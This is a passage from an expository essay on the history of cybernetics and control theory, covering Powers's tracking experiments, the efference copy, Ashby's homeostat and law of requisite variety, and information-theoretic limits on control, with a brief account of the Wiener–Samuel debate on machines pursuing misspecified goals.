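He estimated a loop gain of at least 30 from his data. At that gain, a disturbance that would have moved the cursor 31 units moves it only 1, because the handle cancels the other 30.

The correlation between disturbance and handle was usually above 0.99, while the cursor's correlation with either was usually below 0.1, although the cursor was the subjects' only source of information about the disturbance. A researcher using standard statistical analysis would reject the cursor as a cause of the hand's movements. Powers concluded that the basis of experimental psychology fails for systems of this kind.

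That conclusion is too strong. His data suggested that the error roughly sets the handle's velocity, as in integral action, rather than its position. A handle that wanders up and down passes any given position going up about as often as going down, so over a long run its position is uncorrelated with its velocity, and therefore with the cursor. Comparing the cursor with the handle's velocity would be more likely to reveal the connection. Powers was still right that a variable can govern behaviour without correlating with it in the obvious way.

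In another version, Powers changed how strongly the handle moved the cursor, so that it had only a third as much effect near the centre of the screen as at the edges. Subjects compensated by moving the handle further near the centre, and most noticed no difference. The curve relating disturbance to handle changed shape only because the equipment had changed. When control is good, the relation between stimulus and response reflects the physical link between action and input, and shows little about the organism. Powers called this the behavioural illusion. If a bird turns its head to follow a bug, the precise match between the two movements comes from the geometry of keeping an image still on the retina.

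He also looked for the reference value. When he asked subjects to hold the cursor at a different height of their choice, they did so just as well. He then showed them four cursors, each with its own disturbance, and a single handle that moved two of them one way and two the other. Subjects could hold any one cursor steady while the other three wandered. They could also control something more abstract, such as the difference in height between two cursors. Covering the chosen cursor with cardboard destroyed the control, but covering the others had no effect. The apparatus was the same throughout, so the subject must have chosen what to control and at what value. This offers an answer to Taylor's doubt about identifying goals, since an experimenter can disturb a variable, see whether the system opposes the disturbance, and then block the system's view of that variable.

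### Loops that set other loops' reference values

In his 1973 book *Behavior: The Control of Perception*, Powers arranges loops in a hierarchy. The output of a higher loop sets the reference value of a lower loop instead of commanding muscles directly. Wiener's ship, with its extra feedback loop around the rudder, already has two levels. Suppose the ship is 6 degrees off course and the compass loop calls for half a degree of rudder per degree of error. The rudder's reference value is then 3 degrees. If the rudder is at 1 degree, the lower loop has an error of 2 degrees and runs the motor. When a wave knocks the rudder, the lower loop corrects it, often before the ship's heading has changed enough for the compass loop to respond. Powers proposed nine levels in people, from the intensity of a sensation up to principles and systems of ideas.

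The tracking experiments do not test that hierarchy. Powers wrote that no other outcome was possible for an ideal control system, so the results cannot distinguish between mechanisms that control equally well, including those that use prediction. His equations also leave out the timing of the response, which is reasonable for slow disturbances but not for movements that finish before feedback arrives.

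The theory does worse outside the tracking task. Powers treated a rat that presses a lever for food as controlling its rate of food pellets. If the rat keeps to 2 pellets a minute, it should press 20 times a minute when each pellet requires 10 presses, and 40 times when each requires 20. One free pellet a minute should halve its pressing. Powers cited observations that pressing speeds up when each pellet requires more presses and falls when free food arrives. But in many later experiments, animals ate less as the requirement rose, and when it was high they pressed less too. A loop with low gain, or one competing with other loops, could explain this, but neither would hold the pellet rate constant, as the simple prediction assumes.

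The psychologists Albert Bandura and Edwin Locke objected in 2003 that people do more than reduce errors. A runner who meets a target often sets a harder one, which creates a new error. Powers's hierarchy can explain this, because a higher loop may have raised the lower one's reference value. But unless someone can identify the higher loop independently, the explanation would fit almost anything the runner did.

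### A copy of the command

Powers's loops all subtract a perception from a reference value. The best-known early evidence for a comparison with a prediction instead came from flies. Erich von Holst and Horst Mittelstaedt published it in German in 1950, in *Das Reafferenzprinzip* ("the reafference principle").

When a striped drum turns around a hoverfly, the fly turns with the stripes. When the fly turns by itself inside a stationary drum, the stripes sweep across its eyes in the same way, yet the reflex does not turn it back. Von Holst and Mittelstaedt proposed that the brain keeps a copy of the command it sends to the muscles, the efference copy, and uses it to cancel the sensation that the movement causes, which they called reafference. Any sensation left after the cancellation must come from outside. The usual explanation had been that the brain switches the reflex off during voluntary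 movement.

To decide between the two explanations, they twisted the fly's head 180 degrees about the long axis of its body and fixed it there with wax. This swapped the left and right eyes and reversed the direction of all visual motion. If the reflex were switched off during voluntary movement, the fly should still have walked normally in a stationary drum, but it walked continuously in tight circles.

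In this example, visual motion to the right is positive, and the fly starts a right turn at 10 degrees a second. Normally the stripes appear to move left, giving a signal of −10. The copy predicts −10, so the difference is zero and the reflex does nothing. With the head inverted, the signal is +10. Subtracting the predicted −10 leaves +20, the signal for a drum spinning quickly to the right, so the reflex turns the fly further right. This increases the difference, so the feedback is now positive.

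The argument for a copy of the motor command depends on both the inverted fly's circling and the normal fly's ability to turn freely. A reflex that was always on and used no copy would also make the inverted fly circle, but it would prevent the normal fly from turning freely.

The American neurobiologist Roger Sperry independently reached a similar conclusion in the same year and called the signal a corollary discharge. Fish circled persistently after he surgically turned an eye upside down. The circling continued when he destroyed the balance organs of the inner ear, but stopped when he removed the part of the midbrain that receives signals from the eye. A related effect occurs when a person shuts one eye and presses gently on the lid of the other. The scene jumps, although it stays still when the eye muscles move the eye in a similar way.

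It is less clear whether the fly predicts anything. Suppose its command to turn right gave the stripe-following reflex a new reference value, "stripes moving left at 10 degrees a second". The reflex would subtract the same two numbers, and an inverted head would produce the same runaway circling. The fly would then have one of Powers's hierarchies. To tell whether the fly's nervous system predicts −10 or is set to bring it about, researchers would have to find out what the signal does besides enter the subtraction, for instance whether it also keeps the visual scene steady when no reflex is involved. To predict, the nervous system must also convert a motor command into an estimate of the sensation that will follow. Researchers on human movement call a part that does this a forward model, but for the fly a fixed multiplier might be enough.

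### Where the reference value comes from

A person sets a thermostat's reference value by turning the dial, while in a body other processes may set it. According to *A Recapitulation of the Theory with a Forecast of Several Extensions*, the physiologist Walter Cannon, who introduced the word "homeostasis", had already pointed out that demands on a system can change the value it seeks. In Powers's hierarchy, each level gets its reference values from the level above, so the highest level needs another source. Powers proposed that inheritance fixes the desired values of a few bodily conditions, much like Ashby's essential variables, and that when these conditions depart from those values, the nervous system reorganises itself by trial and error until they recover. In his account, the highest reference values are the ones that have survived this process.

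People are responsible for a machine's reference value, and better feedback does not correct their mistakes in setting it. If they set a thermostat's dial wrongly, a stronger controller keeps the room closer to the wrong temperature, as it would with a faulty thermometer.

Wiener (1960) warned about this on a larger scale in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*. He wrote that people had better be sure that the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really want and "not merely a colorful imitation of it". If owners program a bottle factory for maximum productivity, it may bankrupt them with unsaleable bottles before they learn that they should have stopped production six months earlier. A machine that learned strategy from war games with badly chosen rules for victory might win on points at the cost of national survival. Wiener compared such machines to the magic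 talisman in W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", which grants a man's wish for £200 through compensation for his son's death in a factory accident.

Wiener thought the danger was greatest when a machine acts too fast for anyone to intervene. A person overseeing a machine is part of a feedback loop, and being able to switch the machine off is no use unless that person learns in time that it should be off. Wiener compared an overseer without this information to a patient with tabes dorsalis, whose muscles are healthy but who gets no signals from the legs. He thought learning made the problem worse because it hid from designers many of the steps by which a machine reached its conclusions. He pointed to an IBM program that could beat the man who wrote it at checkers (draughts) after 10 to 20 hours of play and training.

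That man was Arthur Samuel, who replied in *Science* in September 1960. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces the core of his answer. Samuel argued that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that, apart from rare malfunctions, only what people put into it comes out. He held that any intentions it seems to show are the programmer's own, or "subsidiary intentions derived from these" by rules the programmer specified.

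Samuel's account of where a machine's intentions come from is a good reply to the idea that machines might develop a will of their own, and Wiener had invited that reply by writing about slaves who came to dominate their masters. It does not address the bottle factory, which needs no will and does exactly what its owners specified. It also does not show that programmers can foresee what their rules imply. The rules of checkers determine every possible game, and Samuel still lost to his own program. His account is compatible with Wiener's prediction, in a 1949 draft quoted in Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist*, that machines would do what people asked and not what they ought to have asked.

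Samuel (1981) held to his view in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, where he described Wiener's later worries as almost paranoid and largely unjustified, and credited computers with a very large contribution to human progress. He preferred a 1952 paper in which Wiener located the danger of machines in "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings" rather than in any independent will, and the bottle factory is exactly such an embodiment.

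## Ashby's homeostat and adaptation without a model

The controllers described so far work only if they are connected the right way round. A heating thermostat wired to an air conditioner keeps cooling a cold room, and the fly with the inverted head kept circling. People can often adapt to such a reversal. Under a compound microscope, to centre an object that appears on the right, a person has to push the slide further to the right. Students are clumsy at this for a few days before they learn to do it. In *Design for a Brain*, Ashby (1952) asked what kind of machine could make such a change by itself, and why learning usually changes behaviour for the better.

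### Essential variables and stability

Ashby needed a definition of "better" that did not rest on an observer's opinion. He started from the quantities that must stay within limits for an animal to survive, which he called essential variables. Blood glucose concentration, for example, should stay between about 0.06 and 0.18 per cent. He defined behaviour as adaptive if it keeps the essential variables within their limits. Shivering counts, and so does a cat's retreat from a fire that burns too fiercely. Ashby also included the brakes of a car, which limit the stress on the passengers' bones. He asked whether the definition made the Roman soldier who killed Archimedes better adapted than Archimedes, and replied that he was dealing mainly with simpler creatures.

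His definition of stability also refers to limits. A system is stable in a region of possible states if, once started there, it never leaves. If someone warms a thermostatically controlled bath from 37 degrees to 40, the bath may oscillate slightly for ever afterwards and still be stable, as long as its temperature stays between, say, 36 and 40. Behaviour is then adaptive if the animal and its environment together form a system that is stable within the limits of the essential variables. The definition includes the environment because the feedback loop often passes through it. Sweating, for example, cools the body only if the surrounding air is not already saturated.

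Stability belongs to a combination of parts and not to any part alone. Let x and y be the distances of two needles from their central positions, with time in seconds, and let each needle act on the other:

dx/dt = −x + ay

dy/dt = −y + bx

Each needle returns to the centre when left to itself. When the two are joined, they return if ab is less than 1 and move ever further away if it is more. With a = 2 and b = −2, they swing back to rest. If someone reverses b to 2, ab becomes 4 and the deflections soon double about every 0.7 seconds. Reversing a as well makes the pair stable again. Whether a should be 2 or −2 therefore depends on b, and a designer who does not know b cannot choose between them.

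### Ultrastability

An ordinary controller keeps its parameters, such as a and b, whatever happens. Ashby proposed adding a second, slower loop that changes them. This loop does nothing while the essential variables stay within their limits. When one of them goes outside its limits, the loop replaces some of the parameters with new values, and it keeps replacing them until a set of values keeps the essential variables within their limits. Ashby called a system of this kind ultrastable.

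The parameters must stay constant between changes, since otherwise no setting would be tested properly. Ashby used the term step-function for a variable that stays constant and then jumps. An electric fuse behaves this way when the current gets too high. Di Paolo (2006) describes the arrangement as double feedback, with one loop running through the organism's senses and movements and the other from the essential variables to the parameters. He treats step-functions as only one possible way to build the second loop.

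Ashby compared an ultrastable system with an aircraft's automatic pilot. If a mechanic connects an ordinary autopilot to the ailerons in reverse, it makes every roll worse until the aircraft crashes. An ultrastable autopilot would also make the roll worse at first, but when the roll grew large enough, the second loop would change the connections until one levelled the aircraft. This works only if the changes start well before the roll becomes fatal.

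The search is undirected because a failed setting gives no information about what to try next. Some later adaptive controllers, by contrast, estimate the plant's parameters from its responses. The homeostat's behaviour improves only because it replaces bad settings and keeps good ones. Ashby likened this to natural selection.

### The machine

Ashby finished building the homeostat in 1948, partly from surplus Royal Air Force bomb-control switches. Each of its four identical units had a pivoted magnet on top, which carried a wire that dipped into a trough of water. Electrodes at the ends of the trough made the voltage vary along it, so the voltage on the wire depended on where the magnet was pointing. A valve (a vacuum tube) converted that voltage into an output current roughly proportional to the magnet's distance from the centre. The current ran through a coil in each of the four units,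 including its own, and pushed their magnets to one side or the other. Each magnet therefore moved all the others, and their movements changed the currents that were moving it.

Every connection had one control for the direction of the current and another for how much of it got through. There were 16 connections, counting each unit's connection to itself, and so 32 controls. The operator could set these by hand or let a stepping switch take over. Each unit had one stepping switch with 25 positions, and Ashby took the values at those positions from a published table of random numbers. Four switches gave 25⁴, or 390,625, combinations. (His later law of requisite variety deals with how large such a repertoire must be.)

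When a magnet swung about 45 degrees from the centre, a relay closed and that unit's switch moved one position every two or three seconds until the magnet came back. Without the pause between positions, the switch could have moved past a good setting before that setting had time to bring the magnet back from its extreme position.

In the simplest demonstration, a single unit acted on itself. Ashby reversed the connection by hand. The magnet ran out to its limit, the switch moved one step, and the new value happened to bring the magnet back to the centre. When he reversed the connection again, three settings failed before the fourth worked. After each recovery he pushed the magnet aside to check that it would come back.

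The two-unit experiment matches the pair of equations above. Ashby controlled b, the effect of unit 1 on unit 2, and a stepping switch controlled a, the effect of unit 2 on unit 1. When he reversed the sign of b, the magnets moved away from their central positions until the switch reached a value of a that brought them back. Pushing a magnet then showed that a had changed sign too. When he reversed b again, the switch needed three steps to bring the magnets back.

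Ashby also tested the machine with a complication he had not thought of when he built it. He joined two of the magnets with a light glass fibre so that they could move only together. This made the machine unstable, and it searched until it found settings that worked with the fibre in place. When he gently lifted the fibre away, the machine became unstable again, because the settings it had found depended on the fibre.

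### Whether anything in it describes the surroundings

This is adaptation by Ashby's definition, which requires only that the essential variables (here the magnets' positions) stay within their limits. No part of the homeostat served as a model of its surroundings. Ashby had fixed the random numbers before he thought of the glass fibre, and the machine tried each setting without first calculating its effect.

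Without any such calculation, the homeostat can reject a bad setting only after the setting has done some harm, so it cannot cope with surroundings in which the first mistake is fatal. Ashby imagined connecting it to a relay that would release a powerful spring if the machine passed through a particular state. The homeostat would do nothing to avoid that state. Ashby thought this made it a better copy of the brain, because animals have the same weakness. People who poison vermin exploit it by making the first dose lethal.

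The settings do carry information about the surroundings once the search is over. Suppose a coin toss decides whether b is 2 or −2, and the switch can set a to either of the same two values. When the needles have settled, a always has the opposite sign to b, so reading a gives one bit of information about b. Ashby wrote that the homeostat's settings "took notice" of the glass fibre, and in 1970 Conant and Ashby made the much stronger claim that the best and simplest regulators must be models of what they regulate. But the machine only keeps a value that works and never uses it to predict anything. In the full homeostat, several quite different combinations may also suit the same surroundings.

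Ashby thought that living things had to be ultrastable. He gave the example of a drug that slows a frog's heart at every test on one day and speeds it up at every test the next morning. He argued that some variable must have changed overnight but stayed constant during each set of tests, because the results were regular, and that this variable was therefore a step-function. The argument is sound, but it applies equally to an animal that has revised a prediction. To conclude that the animal was ultrastable, Ashby also had to assume that it adapts by trial and error, with each trial unrelated to the last.

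The animal experiments Ashby cited suggest, but do not prove, that nervous systems adapt as the homeostat does. Sperry cut the nerves to the muscles that bend and straighten a spider monkey's arm and rejoined them to the opposite muscles. The arm's movements were badly disordered at first but improved until the monkey could get about almost normally. A homeostat compensates for a reversed connection in much the same way. But when Sperry turned a fish's eye upside down, the fish circled persistently, so a nervous system may be able to reorganise only some of its connections.

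### The time a search takes

Ashby listed several ways in which the homeostat was unlike a brain. It succeeded completely or not at all, whereas a puppy gets steadier on its legs day by day. It also lost its adaptation to one environment when it adapted to another, and had to search again from scratch if it returned to the first, while a child who learns two times three does not forget two times two.

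The homeostat could sometimes find a single setting that suited two environments. When Ashby reversed one connection back and forth, the machine kept searching until it reached a setting that was stable either way. But suppose that each setting has a one in ten chance of suiting any given environment, and that finding one that suits a single environment takes a second on average. Finding one that suits three environments then takes about a minute and a half, and finding one that suits twenty takes 3.2 billion centuries.

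Size causes the same trouble. Ashby considered a system of 1,000 variables, each with a one in two chance of becoming stable in any given second. If all of them have to succeed in the same second, the average wait is

2¹⁰⁰⁰ seconds

or about 3 × 10²⁹¹ centuries. If each variable keeps its success, and the next one starts only when the last has finished, the average wait is 1,000 ÷ ½, or 2,000 seconds, a little over half an hour. If all of them search at once and each keeps its success, any one variable takes 2 seconds on average and the last of the thousand finishes after about 11. (Ashby printed 8 minutes and half a second for these two cases, because he multiplied by the probability where his own formulas divide. The comparison is hardly affected.)

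The number of trials per second is the same in all three cases, so the result depends on whether one part's failure undoes another part's success. Ashby pointed out that a crystal could never form if its billions of molecules all had to fall into place at once. It forms easily because each molecule can join regardless of what the others are doing. The human brain has far more than 1,000 parts, and Ashby concluded that if people learned as a large homeostat would, they would never acquire their adult abilities.

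### Loosely joined parts

The homeostat was slow in this way because every unit acted on every other. A system of many small, unconnected ultrastable parts would avoid the problem, because it could be partly adapted and new adaptations would not disturb old ones. Ashby's example was an experiment on a sea anemone, which was fed alternating scraps of meat and of filter paper soaked in meat juice on one side of its mouth. After eight or ten trials, that side rejected the paper. The other side still accepted it and had to learn separately.

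But an animal whose parts were always separate could not coordinate them, so Ashby proposed an intermediate system, built largely from variables that change under some conditions and stay constant under others. While a variable is constant, it cannot pass on a disturbance, so it separates the parts on either side. When it starts to vary again, the parts rejoin. The system thus breaks up into subsystems that can adapt one at a time, and the boundaries between them shift. Learner drivers, for example, may swerve whenever they change gear. Later they can change gear without affecting the steering, although they can still combine the two when a corner requires it.

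Ashby called a system built this way multistable. In *Volume 20 of W. Ross Ashby's Journal*, from 1956, he recorded a proof that learning parts must be separate, which he thought better than the one in his book. By 1950 he had begun planning a multistable machine called DAMS (Dispersive and Multistable System). He used neon tubes for many of the connections because they conduct only above a certain voltage. When the machine had grown to ten valves, he found it "exceedingly difficult to understand". He worked on it for about two years, and it apparently never settled into a stable pattern.

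Loose connections also help only if the problem can be split into parts that can be solved separately. If every feature of an environment affects every other, a partial success helps little, because the next change is likely to undo it. Ashby accepted this and concluded that in an environment without any constraints, the brain could do no better than search at random.

### The Macy conference

Ashby presented the homeostat to the ninth Macy conference in New York in March 1952. He told the meeting that real environments consist of parts that are separable for a time, though never permanently. Bigelow, who had worked with Wiener on predicting the paths of aircraft, replied that such independence might sound right mathematically but did not exist in the real world. Neither of them had measurements, but Ashby's claim was more modest, since it required the parts to be independent only long enough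 for a system to adapt.

Bigelow also conceded that the machine might be a fine copy of something, but "heaven only knows what". The zoologist Evelyn Hutchinson doubted that invertebrates searched as the machine did. When Henry Quastler, a physician, suggested that organisms surely had methods other than random search, Ashby said he knew of none. That was too strong, because an animal that has learned where food usually is does not search at random. Ashby later attributed any such built-in help to natural selection, which is itself a process of trial and error, but this explains the origin of a better method without showing that none exists.

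Bigelow saw no advantage in random search over systematic search. The homeostat combined the two, because its switches moved through their positions in order and only the values at those positions were random. A different order would have helped only if the designer had known which values were likely to work, which would have meant building in some knowledge of the surroundings.

The longest argument was about whether the machine learned. Ashby asked whether an animal that has learned something behaves differently afterwards. Bigelow agreed that it does, and Ashby answered that the homeostat does too. Bigelow objected that by this standard, a box with a ball bearing inside and a hole in the bottom would be learning if someone kept banging it until the ball fell through. Walter Pitts, a mathematician who had worked with McCulloch, thought the homeostat "a bit better than that".

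Pitts was right, because after a successful search the homeostat corrects new disturbances without searching again, which a ball on the floor does not do. Bigelow's doubt still has some force, because an animal may adapt to a reversal faster after several repetitions, while the homeostat takes as long, on average, to adapt to the tenth reversal as to the first.

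## Requisite variety and the information a regulator needs

The homeostat could adapt only if at least one of its combinations of settings suited its surroundings. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, Ashby derived the law of requisite variety, which states how many different responses any regulator needs, by counting the entries in a table. Later theorems use bits of information instead of this count.

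### Ashby's game

Ashby treated regulation as a game between two players, a disturbance and a regulator. The disturbance picks a row of a table, then the regulator sees the row and picks a column. The entry where they cross is the outcome, and the regulator wins if it is acceptable.

The heated room can supply such a table. Every half-kilowatt of heat eventually keeps the room 5 degrees warmer than the street. If the street can be at six different temperatures and the heater has three settings, the room settles at these temperatures:

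| Street | 0.5 kW | 1 kW | 1.5 kW |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | −5 | 0 | 5 |
| −5 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
| 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 |
| 15 | 20 | 25 | 30 |

If 20 degrees is the only acceptable temperature, the regulator can achieve it when the street is at 5, 10 or 15 degrees, but not when the street is colder.

The table also limits how few different outcomes there can be. No temperature appears twice in a column, so each setting produces a given temperature in only one kind of weather. With three settings, at most three kinds of weather can end in the same temperature, and six kinds must lead to at least two. The regulator can reach this minimum by holding the room at 20 degrees in the three warmer cases and at 5 degrees in the three colder ones. For any table with no repeated entry in a column,

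number of outcomes ≥ number of disturbances / number of responses

Ashby called the number of distinct possibilities variety and usually measured it by its logarithm, which turns the division into a subtraction. Here the disturbances have a variety of 2.58 bits and the responses 1.58 bits, so the outcomes have a variety of at least 1 bit. The regulator can lower that limit only by having more responses.

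A regulator may not be able to reach the limit set by the law of requisite variety. Ashby illustrated the law with a table of nine disturbances and three responses. The law allows as few as three outcomes for this table, but two rows contain only entries that appear in no other row, and the regulator can't get below five.

The law is also only about the number of different outcomes, not how far each one is from the target. In the three colder cases, running the heater at full power would give 5, 10 and 15 degrees. Getting 5 degrees every time would mean fewer outcomes, but nobody would prefer it.

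### Exceptions to the slogan

Ashby summed up the law as "only variety can destroy variety". The Cybernetics Society gives the usual version as "Variety absorbs Variety". Both leave out the law's condition that the same response to two different disturbances always gives different outcomes.

A tortoise's shell breaks this condition. It turns a great many blows and bites into the same outcome, an unharmed tortoise, without making any response. The heated room does something similar when it stores heat and so smooths out fast changes in the weather. Ashby knew about such passive defences and extended the law to cover them. If an outcome can appear up to k times in a column, the minimum number of outcomes is k times smaller. Principia Cybernetica's *The Law of Requisite Variety* writes this as

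V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K

where E stands for the outcomes, D for the disturbances, R for the responses, and K for the variety that passive buffering removes. The slogan applies only to what the buffering lets through.

A regulator can also manage with fewer responses than there are disturbances when several outcomes are acceptable. Suppose the occupant of a room is comfortable at 19, 20 or 21 degrees, and the temperature outside is 4, 5 or 6. A heater fixed at 1.5 kilowatts keeps the room comfortable in all three cases, even though its single response removes none of the variety and three disturbances still give three outcomes. If the temperature outside can be any whole number of degrees from −2 to 6, the heater needs three settings to deal with nine disturbances. The minimum number of responses is the number of disturbances divided by the number of acceptable outcomes. A regulator needs as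 many responses as there are disturbances only if exactly one outcome is acceptable and nothing else absorbs some of the disturbances.

Whether a table meets Ashby's condition can depend on how the outcomes are described. In one of Ashby's puzzles, a butler expects one of three guests. Mr A drinks only sherry or wine, Mrs B only gin or brandy, and Mr C only red wine, brandy or sherry. The cellar holds whisky, gin and sherry. Gin will please Mrs B and sherry will please either man, so two responses are enough for three disturbances. No column repeats an entry if the butler records who drank what, but the table fails the condition if he records only whether the guest was pleased, because the sherry column then contains "pleased" twice.

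Ashby stressed that the law of requisite variety is a theorem about tables. It gives no figure for a country until someone has specified the disturbances, responses and acceptable outcomes, and applications of the law to society often go wrong because they skip this step. Ashby wrote that Hitler's power to regulate Germany was only that of one man, though he added that the future would have to test this. But one order can keep millions of people indoors, and most of what they do there may not matter to a dictator.

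### The law in bits

Counting treats every disturbance alike, however rare it is. Ashby's second version of the law uses entropy, which takes probabilities into account. It assumes that for someone who knows the response, the outcome is at least as uncertain as the disturbance. This corresponds to having no repeats in a column. Knowing the response removes I(D;R) bits of uncertainty about the disturbance, where I is the mutual information, and leaves H(D) − I(D;R). By the assumption, at least that much uncertainty about the outcome remains too, and someone who does not know the response cannot be less uncertain on average. So

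H(E) ≥ H(D) − I(D;R)

Mutual information cannot exceed the entropy of the responses, H(R), so the entropy of the outcomes is also at least H(D) − H(R). This bound is the form closest to the original law.

The version with mutual information is more useful because it shows that varied responses alone don't reduce uncertainty about the room temperature. If the six street temperatures are equally likely and the regulator picks among its three settings at random, its responses have 1.58 bits of entropy but carry no information about the street temperature. The uncertainty about the room temperature then stays at 2.58 bits or more. To reduce it, the regulator has to match its responses to the street temperature.

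Ashby concluded that a regulator's capacity to regulate cannot exceed its capacity as a communication channel. In one of his exercises, a general faces ten enemy divisions, each of which can manoeuvre with a variety of a million bits a day. Ten signallers bring him reports on them, each sending 60 letters a minute for eight hours at 2 bits a letter. That comes to 576,000 bits a day, under 6 per cent of the ten million that complete regulation would require. Even with perfect intelligence about the enemy, he could dictate only 360,000 bits of orders a day. Real generals manage with incomplete regulation, presumably because most differences between manoeuvres do not affect whether they win.

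### Error control and cause control

In Ashby's game the regulator sees the disturbance before acting, but most of the controllers described so far sense only the result. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system*, called such controllers error-controlled, and called a regulator cause-controlled if it gets its information directly from the disturbance.

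Conant and Ashby illustrated the difference with a cow. When the cow's blood cools, a centre in its brain makes the muscles and liver produce more heat. This is error control, because the blood has to cool before the body responds. But when an experimenter puts a sensitive thermometer in the brain and blows ice-cold air past the animal, the brain's temperature rises without falling first, because nerves in the skin detect the cold and the body responds before the blood can cool. They concluded that the error-controlled reflex normally acts only as a reserve.

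The observation is good evidence that cows use cause control. It is weaker evidence that cause control is better, because a rise in temperature is also a deviation, and the cow seems to have overcorrected.

A cause-controlled heater for the room would have a thermometer in the street and supply 0.1 kilowatts for every degree the street is below 20. When the street is at 0 degrees, it holds the room at exactly 20, whereas the error-controlled heater from earlier lets the room settle at 19. If someone then leaves a window ajar, so that the room loses 0.12 kilowatts per degree instead of 0.1, the cause-controlled heater still supplies 2 kilowatts and the room falls to 16.7 degrees. With the error-controlled heater, it falls only to 18.3. Cause control fully corrects for the disturbances its designer anticipated and measured, but not for any others.

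Conant and Ashby nevertheless described error control as "primitive and demonstrably inferior", because it must always leave some variation in the outcome. Ashby had explained why in his book, using the example of a room so well air-conditioned that, with the blinds down, nobody inside can tell what the weather is like. A regulator with only an indoor thermometer can't tell either, and the better it works, the less information it gets about the weather.

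He also gave a stricter argument. Suppose the regulator's response depends only on the present outcome. The outcome then determines the response, and therefore the column. Since no column repeats an entry, the outcome also determines the disturbance. Different disturbances must therefore give different outcomes, so the regulator has removed no variety.

This is true of the error-controlled heater. Two street temperatures still produce two room temperatures, but feedback reduces the difference between them from 5 degrees to 1. There are as many outcomes as before, but they are closer together, which is what regulation means for most purposes. Ashby accepted that when errors vary in size, small ones can supply the information that prevents large ones.

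### Predictable disturbances

Ashby's argument also leaves out memory. A regulator that remembers earlier errors can respond differently to the same present outcome, and it may then be able to remove the error entirely. Suppose the deviation from the target at step k is

e(k) = d(k) + u(k)

where d is the disturbance and u the correction, which the controller must choose before it measures e(k). Since the controller has a record of its last correction, it can subtract that from the last deviation to find the last disturbance. Let it assume that the next disturbance will be the same and set u(k) = −d(k−1).

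If the disturbance is always 3, the deviations are 3, 0, 0, 0 and so on. The controller makes just one error, although errors are its only source of information. Its rule is a form of integral action, the standard case of exact error control. If the disturbance alternates between 3 and −3, a controller designed for alternation does equally well.

If a fair coin decides whether each disturbance is 1 or −1, predicting the next disturbance from earlier ones does not help. Whatever correction the controller chooses, two deviations remain equally likely, so there is 1 bit of uncertainty at every step. A controller that assumes the last disturbance will recur does worse than one that does nothing, because its deviations are −2, 0 or 2, with an average square of 2 instead of 1. A partly predictable disturbance, which repeats its last value nine times in ten, leaves at least 0.47 bits of uncertainty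 per step. In general, the entropy of each deviation is at least the uncertainty that remains about the next disturbance when all the earlier ones are known.

Conant and Ashby's claim is therefore right about the first error and about whatever is unpredictable in later disturbances, but wrong if it means that every error-controlled regulator keeps making errors forever. Conant's earlier paper, *The Information Transfer Required in Regulatory Processes* (1969), fits this better. It described error-controlled regulators as coding devices that work by "taking advantage of constraints in the input sequence". A constraint here is any regularity that makes some sequences of disturbances less likely than others, so a sequence of fair coin tosses has none.

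### Touchette and Lloyd's bound

Ashby's law compares the regulator's responses with a disturbance. A more recent theorem, which Touchette and Lloyd (2004), in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, proved for a single step of control, concerns the state of the plant. Let X be the state before the controller acts, X′ the state afterwards, and C the action it chooses. Then

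H(X) − H(X′) ≤ ΔH_open + I(X;C)

The left-hand side is the reduction in uncertainty about the state. On the right, ΔH_open is the largest reduction that any one fixed action could achieve without a measurement, and I(X;C) is the information the controller's choice carries about the initial state. Each bit of measurement lets the controller reduce uncertainty by at most one bit more than open-loop control could.

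The proof treats a closed-loop controller as a collection of open-loop ones. Each measurement narrows the range of possible states, and the controller then applies one fixed action to that range. That action can remove at most ΔH_open from the uncertainty left after the measurement. Averaging over the measurements gives the bound.

In the simplest example, the state is a single bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the controller can either leave it alone or flip it. Without a sensor, neither action reduces the uncertainty. With a perfect sensor, the controller flips every 1 and leaves every 0, so the result is always 0 and the uncertainty falls by one bit. If the sensor is wrong one time in ten, it supplies 0.53 bits of information about the state, and the uncertainty falls by the same amount.

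A controller can also waste the information it receives. Suppose a thermometer's random errors are as large, on average, as the temperature deviations it measures. Each reading then supplies half a bit of information. A controller that corrects each measured deviation in full gains nothing, because it replaces the real deviation with the thermometer's error. Touchette and Lloyd found that correcting only half of each measured deviation uses all of the available information. The right fraction depends on the size of the deviations relative to the errors, which the designer has to know.

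With one bit of measurement, a controller can reduce uncertainty by over one bit more than the best open-loop action does. Suppose a ball is equally likely to be in any of four boxes. Action A moves it to box 1 if it is in box 1 or 2, and otherwise leaves it alone. Action B moves it to box 1 if it is in box 3 or 4, and otherwise moves it from 1 to 3 or from 2 to 4. Either action by itself reduces the uncertainty from 2 bits to 1.5. If a sensor shows which pair of boxes the ball is in, which is 1 bit of information, the controller can choose the action that puts the ball in box 1 every time. The remaining uncertainty is then zero, 1.5 bits lower than with either action alone.

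This is consistent with the theorem because ΔH_open is the best result over all possible starting distributions, not only the actual one. Action A removes one bit if the ball is certain to be in box 1 or 2, so the bound is 1 + 1 = 2 bits. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, which stated the theorem earlier, referred only to the maximum decrease under open-loop control, which is easy to misread as the maximum for the actual starting distribution.

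### The data-rate theorem

An unstable plant needs a continuing supply of information, because its behaviour keeps creating new uncertainty. Take the system

x(k+1) = 2x(k) + u(k) + w(k)

where u is the control and the noise w can take any value between −1 and 1. Left alone, any deviation of x from zero doubles at each step. Suppose a sensor sends the controller one bit per step.

If the controller can initially place x only within an interval of width L, one bit can narrow this to L/2. The plant then doubles the width back to L, and the noise adds 2. The control can shift the interval but cannot shrink it, so the uncertainty grows by 2 at every step and x eventually exceeds any limit. Without the noise, one bit per step would be just enough to keep the interval at its original width.

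With three possible symbols per step instead of two, the width changes from L to (2/3)L + 2 at each step and settles at 6, so the controller can keep x within 3 of zero. Three symbols carry at most log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. The controller needs an average of more than one bit per step, so allowing the third symbol on only one step in ten would also work, though x would swing more widely.

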